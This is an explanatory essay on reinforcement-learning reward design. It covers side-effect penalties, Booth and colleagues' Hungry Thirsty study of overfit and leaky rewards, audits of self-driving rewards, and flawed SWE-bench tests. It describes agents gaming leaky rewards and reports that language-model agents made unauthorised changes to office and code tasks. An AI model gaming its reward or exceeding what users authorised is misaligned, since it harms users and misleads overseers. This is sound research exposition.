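$$r'(s)=r(s)-\lambda\,d(s,s_{\text{base}})$$

Here d measures how far the present state s is from some baseline state, and λ sets the weight on that distance. In the grid with the movable box, let d count the objects that the agent can no longer put back. Shoving the box into the corner then earns 45 − λ and going round it still earns 43, so going round is better for any λ above 2. The designer doesn't have to mention the box, and the same penalty would also protect a vase.

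It would also protect things that ought to change. If a robot's job is worth 50 points and involves cutting open 20 parcels, a λ of 2.5 cancels the job's value, and the robot does best to stand still. The designer has to set λ between 2 and 2.5, and a workable range isn't guaranteed to exist. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* makes the general objection that such penalties count all irreversible effects, including the ones people want.

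For any penalty of this kind, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) separates the choice of baseline state from the choice of how to measure the present state's deviation from it. Amodei and colleagues had already described several baselines and their problems. The table shows how these baselines and problems, and one further problem, apply to the library.

| Baseline | What can go wrong in the library |
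|---|---|
| The state at the start | A reader borrowing a book counts as a change, so the robot gains by stopping her |
| What would have happened if the robot had never acted | After catching a falling lamp, the robot gains by smashing it, because the lamp would otherwise have broken |
| What would happen if the robot stopped now | A robot holding a heavy pile of books drops it if its motors stop, so dropping the books counts as no change |
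| What a cautious robot known to be safe would do | Somebody has to have built the cautious robot already |

Choosing a measure of deviation is no easier. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which counts as constant or as always changing depending on how the designer represents it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the same worry about the law of inertia, the assumption that most things stay the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. By that definition, turning off the fridge changes every particle in the universe. Most things stay the same only if you describe the world with sensible properties, so a designer who picks the properties for a penalty is again deciding what matters.

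Some later penalties don't compare states feature by feature. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) proposes a penalty meant to preserve the agent's ability to pursue other goals. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, with a baseline policy to keep it from interfering with other people. Measures of ability have problems too. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment, a measure of how precisely an agent can control what happens next. A button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses would add little empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. The penalty might also lead an agent to break a vase now to remove its option of breaking it later.

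Another way to fill the gaps is to infer what people care about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* infers this from the state of the environment when the robot first arrives. If a vase is still standing in a busy corridor, the people who use the corridor have probably avoided knocking it over on purpose. Inverse reward design starts by treating the written reward as incomplete, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes it as avoiding side effects "to some degree".

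Agents built on language models still make changes that users haven't authorised, even though their training text includes a great deal about what people leave unsaid. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but the rate was still 8.4% on tasks that contained traps and no ambiguity. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which studies coding agents, calls the combination of success and damage "harmful success" and warns that a completed task may reassure users who would otherwise have looked for damage. These models were following requests, so the figures don't measure how well anyone writes rewards. But a reward based only on reaching the goal would have given full marks to every successful run, including the one in eight or so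 that made an unauthorised change.

### Prediction and value

A logician could object that none of this is the frame problem, because McCarthy and Hayes asked what follows from a description of an action, while a reward designer asks what is worth having. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) divides the original problem into a representational part, how to write down what doesn't change, and an inferential part, how to work it out. Neither part involves anybody's preferences. *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) complains that philosophers had already extended the term to objections that were "merely superficially related", and applying it to rewards could be another example.

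The objection is right about the technical problem. But the solution to that problem relies on the fact that most things stay put, and designers have no similar fact to help them work out which changes people would mind. A missing reward term is also harder for a robot to detect than a wrong prediction. If the robot wrongly predicts that a vase will stay intact, it will find the pieces and can correct its model. But if it correctly predicts that the vase will break and has no reward term for the vase, its reward won't register a mistake.

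But the qualification problem carries over rather well. In both cases someone has a short statement that is true in normal circumstances, the list of exceptions has no natural end, and an ordinary listener would fill them in without being asked. The difference is that an exception to a rule about telephones only makes the rule fail now and then, while an optimiser may search for exceptions to a reward. Amodei and colleagues claimed only an intuitive connection, which seems about right. The comparison explains why a designer can't finish the list. It doesn't supply a default to replace the list, because a penalty on change is itself a guess that people like things roughly as they are. Amodei and colleagues defend that guess by arguing that the present state of a place often reflects what people want. That is plausible for a tidy office, but much less so when someone is using the robot to clear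 out a room.

### A designer without biases

The explanation so far has depended little on the designer's psychology. The designer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no blind spots but cannot mention every attribute. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) consider gaps inevitable in any model of a complex real setting, whether a person builds the model or a machine learns it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that economists likewise explain gaps in contracts partly by the cost of filling them. If an unbiased designer with a deadline would also leave things out, it is odd to call such omissions a cognitive cause of leaky rewards.

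An example with invented numbers helps separate the effect of limited time from the effect of a designer's biases. Suppose a robot could disturb 1,000 things in a building. Ranked by expected harm, disturbing the second is half as serious as disturbing the first, the third is a third as serious as the first, and so on. Writing and testing a penalty for each takes 15 minutes, so a designer can write 160 in a 40-hour week. An unbiased designer who starts with the most serious covers about 76% of the total harm. A colleague who works in the same order but feels finished after 40 penalties covers 57%. A third designer, who writes 160 penalties in whatever order they occur to her, would cover about 16% if that order had nothing to do with how serious the harms are.

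The deadline therefore accounts for the missing 24%, and the designers' thinking accounts for the rest. If each of the 840 things left out has an independent 1% chance of giving the robot a shortcut, the chance that none of them does is about 0.02%. So even the unbiased designer, who makes the best possible use of the week, almost certainly writes a leaky reward function, though its gaps are less serious.

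The number of things that should stay unchanged depends on the world, and designers' psychology affects which of them they leave out. Researchers could look for this effect in finished reward functions. If designers mostly run out of time, they would probably leave out constraints that are minor or slow to write. Lack of time is a poor explanation for a function that penalises jerky arm movements but has no term for hitting people.

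## How experts tune rewards to their own algorithms and test runs

The library robot's designer found both exploits by watching the robot run, and most people who write reward functions work in much the same way. They write a version, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, and revise the reward until they like the result. This catches some leaks. But the designer accepts the final version because one algorithm behaved well with it in a few test runs, and those runs may be a poor guide to how agents will behave with other algorithms, longer training or a different layout of the same task.

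### Write, train, watch, revise

Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* divides the loop into four steps. The designer proposes a learning problem, including its reward function, and picks an algorithm to test it with. She then trains a policy and, if the policy isn't right, changes the problem, mostly its reward function, and tries again.

Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design. They asked researchers who had published reward functions for self-driving cars how they had designed them, and the teams behind eight papers replied. All eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% of them had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Both samples are small, and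 the eight teams are only the ones that replied, but the results agree. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the method's joke name as "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks.

Knox and colleagues object to this tuning in principle, because a reward function defines the problem and nobody should alter a problem to suit one candidate solution. They also worry that a designer tunes the function in one setting and then uses it in others where she has never tried it. For instance, they suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than any test agent. Extra training can expose a leak that the tests missed, as in the Atari game where Pan and colleagues saw true performance fall only after longer training.

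They accept two kinds of trial and error. A designer may freely tune a shaping reward if she keeps it separate from the reward that defines the task. She may also change the main reward if watching the agent has changed her mind about what the task is. The library designer's second patch was of this kind, because she had learned from watching the robot that a book in the right place isn't always one that a reader returned. If she had halved a penalty because the robot was learning slowly, she would have been changing the problem to help the algorithm.

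### The Hungry Thirsty task

Booth and colleagues studied what trial and error does to reward functions in a small world called Hungry Thirsty, which they adapted from a 2009 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. The world is a square grid, either 4 or 6 cells wide, with some internal walls. Food lies in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

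The true task metric is the number of steps in which the agent isn't hungry. To do well, the agent has to walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, walk back to the water, drink, and set out again.

Booth and colleagues write a designer's four numbers as [a, b, c, d], the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true metric is therefore [0, 0, 1, 1]. Singh, Lewis and Barto had found that [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5] worked best in a version of the task without a time limit. It penalizes being only hungry slightly less than being hungry and thirsty, so an agent that is both gains a little by drinking, even before it finds food. Hints like this help many algorithms learn the task faster.

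The world is useful for an experiment because researchers can calculate the best policy for any reward function and know exactly what the designer is supposed to want, both of which are rare in real projects.

### What it means to overfit a reward

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on the examples used to train it and badly on new ones. Booth and colleagues apply the idea to reward functions. They call the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment a learning context. Let D₁ be the contexts a designer has tried, D the wider range of contexts, and M the true task metric. A reward function r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is an alternative r₂ such that

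$$
\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M\mid r_1]>\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M\mid r_2]
\quad\text{and}\quad
\mathbb{E}_{D}[M\mid r_1]<\mathbb{E}_{D}[M\mid r_2]
$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r₁ keeps the agent fed for 90 steps with the designer's algorithm and for 10 steps with each of three others, while r₂ keeps it fed for 60 steps with each of the four. The designer prefers r₁ because she has tested it only with her own algorithm. Across the four algorithms, r₁ averages 30 steps and r₂ averages 60.

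The definition treats the contexts a designer tries as a random sample. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has tested a reward with one algorithm will probably keep the algorithm and change a setting next. Her tests are then more alike and less informative than a random sample would be.

An overfit reward function isn't necessarily leaky. It may rank the intended behaviour first but still be hard for another algorithm to learn from, so the agent fails at the task without gaming the reward. But judging rewards only by what one algorithm learns can produce both faults, because the designer will also accept a leaky function if that algorithm doesn't find the leak.

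It is also possible to defend tuning a reward to an algorithm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the designer's problem as a search for

$$
R^{*}\in\arg\max_{R}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\bigr]
$$

where 𝒜 is the learning procedure, 𝒜_M(R) is the policy it produces in environment M when trained on reward R, and F is the designer's own score for that policy. The learning procedure is part of the formula, so the best reward will generally depend on it. An engineer who will only ever use one algorithm in one building loses nothing by suiting the reward to both.

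Problems arise when other people treat R as the definition of the task. Booth and colleagues give the example of an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it was useful. If they tuned R with the component in place, removing it may lower the scores only because R no longer suits the algorithm.

### Thousands of rewards, several learners

To find out how much a reward function's success depends on the learning context, Booth and colleagues gave each of the four slots one of nine values between −1 and 1. After discarding functions that obviously make endless drinking the best policy, they had 5,196 left. They tested each one with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state. They varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the estimates.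 For each combination of reward function and settings, they trained ten agents for 2,000 runs each.

They then compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN estimates the return of each action, much as Q-learning does, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy more directly. Training one agent with these takes 3 to 11 minutes, so the researchers used only 107 reward functions. People in their expert study wrote them all, and each was correct at least when food and water were close together.

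For each pair of contexts, the researchers ranked the reward functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The last column gives the chance that both contexts put two randomly chosen functions in the same order, which is (1 + τ)/2, ignoring ties. A chance of 50% means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other.

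| Contexts compared | Reward functions | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
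| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |

Some reward functions did well in one context and badly in another. With Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.8, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] kept the agent fed for about 47 of the 200 steps, averaged over training. With a discount factor of 0.99, it kept the agent fed for about 6. This may be because an agent that always receives −1 has a return of about −5 with the lower discount factor and −100 with the higher one, so with the higher one its estimates have to change much more before they settle.

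The function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] worked with DDQN but failed with A2C. DDQN agents stayed fed for about 46 steps per run, while A2C agents were fed for only one step in about 47 runs. The function gives a reward of 0.2 for every step the agent spends hungry but not thirsty, so A2C may have learned to wait by the water before it discovered food. Because the researchers had picked this function for its extreme result, they trained another 30 agents with each algorithm. The gap shrank by nearly half, to about 28 steps with DDQN and 3 with A2C, but remained large and statistically significant.

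The best function also differed in every comparison of settings and in five of the six comparisons of algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did better with the true task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], than with any other function the experts had written.

The low correlations are a little less alarming than they look, because training is random and noise in each function's score pulls τ towards zero even if the underlying rankings agree. Comparing two batches of agents trained in the same context would show how much noise contributes. With only 107 functions, τ could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. Many of the 5,196 functions also came from filling slots mechanically, so some of the disagreement is about the order of functions that no designer would consider. But the disagreement extends to the best functions. When Booth and colleagues compared the best function for one setting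 with the top three from another, over 1,000 agents each, it was significantly better in 16 of 18 tests.

### Thirty experts and an hour each

The same researchers then watched 30 people from four American research universities design rewards for this world. The group included 17 doctoral students, 5 research master's students, 7 advanced undergraduates and 1 postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The first 12 used the larger grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 the smaller one.

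Booth and colleagues had notes from the sessions coded for recurring themes and found that participants reasoned, guessed, tested hypotheses, chose numbers at random and relied on folklore. One said of a setting that scales all rewards up or down, "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important". About half pointed to a specific error at least once before changing a reward. Others had less basis for their choices, like the participant who graded three of the states and decided to give the fourth "some arbitrary small value".

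Participants tried about four reward functions on average, and 93% tried more than one. All but one shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. They may have expected it to fail because the true metric is too sparse to learn from in many tasks, and an hour leaves little time to check when an agent can take several minutes to train. Shaping is also hard to resist. Booth and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto, despite their own advice, add an exploration bonus to the reward of one of their agents.

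The researchers checked each participant's final reward function by calculating the best policy under it and the participant's chosen discount factor. They counted the function as valid if this policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy under the true metric did. The check uses no learning algorithm, so it detects leaks rather than overfitting.

| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
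|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

Sixteen of 30 trained people wrote a leaky reward function, even though it had only four numbers. Most of the 16 worked when the food was near and failed when it was far away.

The loop helps explain this. Food and water can occupy the corners in 12 ways, 4 of which put them opposite each other. Participants had to write a reward function that worked for all 12, but each time they trained an agent, the program picked one arrangement at random. If all 12 were equally likely, a participant who tested a function once had a two in three chance of not seeing food and water in opposite corners. After two tests, the chance was still four in nine. A participant could watch the agent eat and submit the function without ever seeing an arrangement in which the agent would have stayed at the water.

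### Grading states one at a time

Luck with the corners made errors harder to notice, but Booth and colleagues mainly blame the habit of grading each state without considering how long the agent would spend there. Participant P25, whose agent drank forever, arrived at [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] this way. Under this function, even a lucky trip to food nine steps away earns less than staying at the water, and the average trip earns even less.

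Booth and colleagues found the best policy by computer. The hand calculation below is not theirs, and it simplifies the task by ignoring discounting and assuming that one drink always cures thirst. A round trip starts just after one drink and ends with the next. If the agent gets thirsty on the way to the food, it turns back. Otherwise it eats until it gets thirsty, which takes ten steps on average, and then walks back.

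The agent reaches the food on 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of trips. On average, it walks outward for (1 − 0.39)/0.1 ≈ 6.1 steps, needs as many to return, and eats for 0.39 × 10 ≈ 3.9 steps.

| Part of the trip | Average steps | Average reward under [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Walking towards the food | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Eating | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Walking back thirsty | 6.1 | −6.1 |
| Drinking | 1.0 | 0.3 |
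| Whole round trip | 17.1 | −1.4 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 × 17.1, or about 5.1, in the same time. Over 200 steps, an agent that fetches food gets a return of about −17 and is fed for about 45 steps, while one that stays at the water gets 60 and never eats. If the agent can get thirsty again in the same step as it drinks, staying returns about 34, still far better than −17.

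The biggest item in the table is the walk home while thirsty. Another participant thought the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too high, "because the agent knows it will be penalized on the way back". The agent has to pass through that state to do the job well, so a heavy penalty discourages the job, even though it feels right as a grade for the worst state.

The calculation also shows why the same function can pass one test and fail another. For a walk of d steps, let x = 0.9^d be the chance of arriving before thirst strikes. The average reward per step for an agent that fetches food is then

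$$
\frac{16.95\,x-8}{21-10\,x}
$$

With food three steps away, as in adjacent corners of the smaller grid, this comes to 0.32, just above the 0.30 for staying at the water. At four steps it drops to 0.22, so staying earns more. The participant who saw the danger in advance and still rewarded waiting at the water wrote [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. A similar calculation for that function gives 0.62 at three steps and 0.39 at nine, compared with 0.50 for staying. The function should therefore work when the food is near and fail when it is far, which is what Booth and colleagues found.

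If P25's rewards are changed to [−0.02, 0.1, −0.01, 1], which keeps the states in the same order, fetching food from nine steps away averages 0.23 a step, against 0.10 for staying, so the ranking itself was not the problem. A ranking shows only which of two states is better. The agent's choice also depends on how much better that state is, how long the agent can stay there and how much reward it loses getting there. Judging one state at a time leaves all of this out.

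Knox gives an even smaller example of the same error. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal as quickly as possible, and the designer gives it a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The agent gets the most reward by repeatedly stepping away from the goal and back towards it, instead of reaching it. A reward of -1 for every step until the goal would make the return equal to minus the time taken, which is what the designer wanted to measure. Knox asks whether the word "reward" is partly to blame. In everyday use a reward recognises something good, and it's natural to give the biggest one to the best state.

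### How much overfitting the expert study shows

In the study's initial computer experiments, the researchers could train the same reward functions in every context. Overfitting was harder to detect among the participants, because they changed their rewards, algorithms and settings all at once. Booth and colleagues therefore tested every reward function each participant had tried with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C, instead of the participant's own algorithm and settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with at least one of the three algorithms, any rejected function beat the final one by at least 20,000 fed steps across 5,000 runs, averaged over ten agents.

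By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted. This count excludes eight others because they had either tried only one reward function or submitted one that was wrong even with the food nearby.

In the clearest case, participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which kept DDQN agents fed for about 28 steps per run, but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which managed about one step in five runs. Dividing the second function by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], nearly the same as the first. Multiplying all rewards by 100 doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes a learning algorithm's updates much larger, so settings that suited the small rewards may not suit the large ones. Participants could apparently choose a reward scaling factor, since two of them discussed its value. The standard settings may therefore have made P20's final choice look worse than it did with P20's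 own settings.

If so, P20's function would still be overfit under the formal definition, because it would depend on one combination of settings. But the definition also requires the final function to be better than the alternative in the contexts the designer tried, and a test that discards those contexts can't check this. Some of the 15 may have picked a function that was worse by every standard, which is easy to do after watching one lucky run.

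The threshold also makes overfitting fairly easy to find, because it amounts to only four steps per run out of 200. Someone who tried four reward functions had rejected three, and each of those could beat the final one with any of three algorithms, which makes nine comparisons. If each comparison had a 10% chance of crossing the threshold through noise alone, and the comparisons were independent, at least one would cross it 61% of the time. The real chance is unknown, but training in this world is noisy. In the comparison of DDQN and A2C, the researchers' 90% bounds on an average of 30 agents extend about 44,000 in either direction. Those bounds are deliberately cautious, but the threshold of 20,000 is well inside them, and the overfitting test averaged only ten agents. Booth and colleagues give an alternative measure of overfitting in an appendix. P20's gap of 137,000 is too big to dismiss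 as noise, but the figure of 68% probably includes some much less convincing cases.

The participants also had an incentive to fit the reward to their own algorithm. They received $40 for the session and another $10 if an agent trained with their reward, algorithm and settings finished in the top ten. Their pay didn't depend on how the reward worked with anyone else's algorithm, so tuning it to their own was a sensible way to win the bonus and doesn't show that they had misunderstood anything. The leaks are better evidence of error, because participants were supposed to write rewards that worked wherever the food and water were.

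These findings come from one small world and one hour of work, and all but one of the participants were students. Professionals with more time might test more arrangements and find their mistakes. They might also revise many more times against the same few tests, and so have more opportunity to overfit. Since the researchers supplied all four states, the study provides no evidence about omitted constraints.

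### Later studies of the same loop

Nobody seems to have repeated the expert study directly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) also used Hungry Thirsty, with 11 practitioners, but they chose between reward functions the researchers supplied, with different kinds of assistance, and tried to satisfy someone else's preferences.

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, studied people without expertise in AI. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they filled in a table of scores meant to make an agent behave as shown. Each row was a fact about the world and each column an action, and participants could leave entries at zero. They got 53% of the reward tables wrong. The share of experts who wrote invalid functions in Hungry Thirsty was also 53%,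 but the match means little because the tasks in *Goals vs. Rewards* involved no chance and the agents could not get stuck in loops, which was the main danger for P25's agent.

The experiment doesn't fully fill the gap in the expert study. Participants could leave facts out, but they never had to think of one, because the table listed all six or seven relevant facts. Of the reward tables, 36% were correct but had more entries than necessary, and only 9% were correct but incomplete, meaning that some other behaviour scored as well as the one in the video. Rani and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they warn that the results may not apply to more complex settings. The results for the incorrect answers are also unclear. In their table of results, the researchers attribute these answers to missing entries, but in the text they report that 75% of the incorrect goal descriptions, which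 participants wrote for comparison, had wrong facts added.

Another 15 people did the reverse task. They saw a finished reward table, picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce, and were right 91% of the time. This fits the suspicion that people can often judge what a reward encourages once they see the behaviour, and that thinking of the behaviour is harder.

Other researchers have automated this trial and error with language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of Eureka, a system used to teach a simulated robot arm to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions, and the system trained one policy on each with PPO for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the reward function that produced the best policy and prompted the language model to improve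 it. Like a human designer, Eureka selected reward functions by what one algorithm learned from them in a fixed time, so it would also have rejected a sound reward function that PPO learned from slowly.

The paper also reports that later rounds bring smaller gains, and suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the models mainly adjust the weights. If so, a constraint missing from the first draft will probably still be missing after many rounds.

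People who build these systems may also overfit, by choosing features that help only on the tasks they test. The researchers tested 30 features, including many of their own, across nine tasks and three existing systems, and only four clearly helped. But tuning on a few tasks doesn't always cause overfitting. The researchers also improved one system by trying 24 variants on just four robot-arm tasks. The resulting system and a version that differs in one setting took the top two places across 21 tasks, and kept them when the researchers excluded every task used during development.

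Testing on new tasks protects against overfitting, but it can't reveal a leak in a scoring method that all the tests use, like the leak that let simulated humanoids earn high rewards by flailing.

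## What audits of published rewards and tests find missing

Unlike the participants in the Hungry Thirsty experiment, researchers who write rewards for their own work choose the terms themselves, and their papers show what they left out. Different designers should leave similar gaps if omissions come from habits of thought that most people share, but the gaps should be more or less random if the cause is individual carelessness.

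### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They found 13 and added six from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for closer study and wrote to the authors for missing details.

The auditors had to write to the rewards' designers because only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its learning problem, meaning the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a run. These details affect what an audit finds. For example, one of the ten rewards deducts a point whenever a run ends, and runs end at collisions and red-light violations, among other things. A reader who knew only the formula would think its designers had forgotten to penalize collisions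 and red-light violations.

The audit had eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four in the table has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Possible problem | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| The reward gives hints on how to drive instead of measuring results | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| The reward ranks a clearly worse trip above a better one | 7 of the 9 rewards that allowed a comparison |
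| The reward tolerates too much risk | All 9 |
| Trained agents exploit a loophole | No blatant cases and one subtle one |
| An attribute is missing | No count |
| Two attributes measure the same thing | No count |
| The designers tuned the reward by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| The paper describes the problem incompletely | 9 of 10 papers |

The hints in the first row include penalties for changing lanes, straying from the middle of the lane and steering away from straight ahead. Good drivers usually avoid all three. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian acting unpredictably.

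### How many crashes a reward accepts

Knox and colleagues compared the returns for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards give the car that crashes a higher return. For example, the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes earns about 501 points and the parked car earns none.

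The other two rewards rank the parked car higher, so the next question is how much risk they accept. Suppose a car completes a fraction p of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest. Driving and staying parked earn the same on average when

$$
G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}
$$

David Isele and colleagues published one of these two rewards in 2018, for a car crossing a junction. It gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assumed that the crossing is about 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, and that a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds.

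| Trip | Steps | Cost of the steps | Goal or collision | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the junction | 20 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Never moves | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With these returns, the equation gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly five successful crossings for every crash. Five full crossings and half of the sixth cover about 110 metres. An agent therefore gets a higher return from driving than from staying still as long as it crashes less than once every 110 metres. This calculation ignores discounting, but including the paper's discount factor of 0.99 raises the distance only to about 145 metres.

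The most cautious of the nine rewards requires a car to drive about one kilometre per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers crash about 2,000 times less often than that. For Isele's reward to require even a drunk teenager's safety record at the junction, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

Knox and colleagues accept that an untrained agent facing such a penalty can soon learn never to move, and they suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The low penalties may therefore have been a deliberate aid to learning. But eight of the ten papers they studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the reward that defined the task. They also say that one of the nine rewards comes from a racing game and should not be judged by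 the standards of real roads.

These results mostly involve wrong weights. Eight of the ten rewards penalise collisions, and the two exceptions are the racing game and a task where collisions appear to be impossible. The most dangerous fault in the audit therefore concerns the collision penalty, which nearly every designer had included.

### Comfort, fuel and wear

Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that a full measure of driving would need: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. They don't count how many rewards lack each one, but the descriptions of all ten rewards in their appendix show that none has a term for fuel or wear. Only two account for red lights, and only one has a term that its designers say makes the ride smoother.

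Passenger comfort is also often missing in a larger sample. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) name nine papers that omit it entirely and call this a consistent pattern. They also cite 13 papers that penalise uncomfortable driving, such as hard braking or sharp steering, so many designers do consider it. Their sample partly overlaps with the earlier one, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

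The audits also found cruder versions of other terms. About a dozen papers use a fixed penalty for any collision, so scraping a wall at walking pace is penalized as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Many rewards measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn reward while driving away from its destination.

The gaps overlap more than they would by chance. If ten designers each picked four of the eight attributes at random, the chance that all ten would leave out both fuel and wear would be about one in five million. Designers choose attributes deliberately, though, and all ten may have reasonably judged that fuel matters less than crashing.

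Designers also learn from one another. Five of the ten papers used the CARLA simulator, and three of those, including the paper that introduced CARLA, set the time limit for a run at however long the route would take at 10 kilometres an hour. The three teams probably did not choose that speed independently. If teams copied the time limit, they may also have copied ideas about what to reward, and the ten papers would then contain fewer than ten independent decisions.

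### Tests that reject correct programs

Programmers' tests can serve as the reward function for a language model learning to write code, and benchmarks use tests to score finished models. A set of tests leaks if it passes a program that the programmers would reject, and it can also be too strict, failing a program that they would accept.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and has to change the project's code without seeing the tests, which come from the developers' own solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

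- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests require a particular way of writing the solution. For one problem they import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appears in the description, so a correct solution without that function fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for something that the description doesn't ask for. One set of tests comes from a change that fixed three bugs, while the description mentions only one of them.
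- The remaining 5.1% have other flaws.

OpenAI calls the tests in the first group narrow and those in the second wide. Both groups reject correct work, although their names suggest opposite faults.

The Decoder reported that 59.4% of the whole benchmark's tasks were flawed, but OpenAI had audited only the 27.6% that its o3 model often failed. The 82 flawed problems it found make up 16% of the benchmark, and the unaudited problems may include more. OpenAI's sample also hides leaks, because models tend to pass tests that accept wrong answers, so problems with such tests are unlikely to be among those o3 failed. The audit is therefore good evidence that many tests are too strict, but it provides almost no evidence of how many are too loose. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI may have a strategic interest, since answers that have leaked into training data can inflate the scores of OpenAI's rivals.

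Many of these flaws had survived an earlier expert review. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 problems for such flaws, three to a problem, and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

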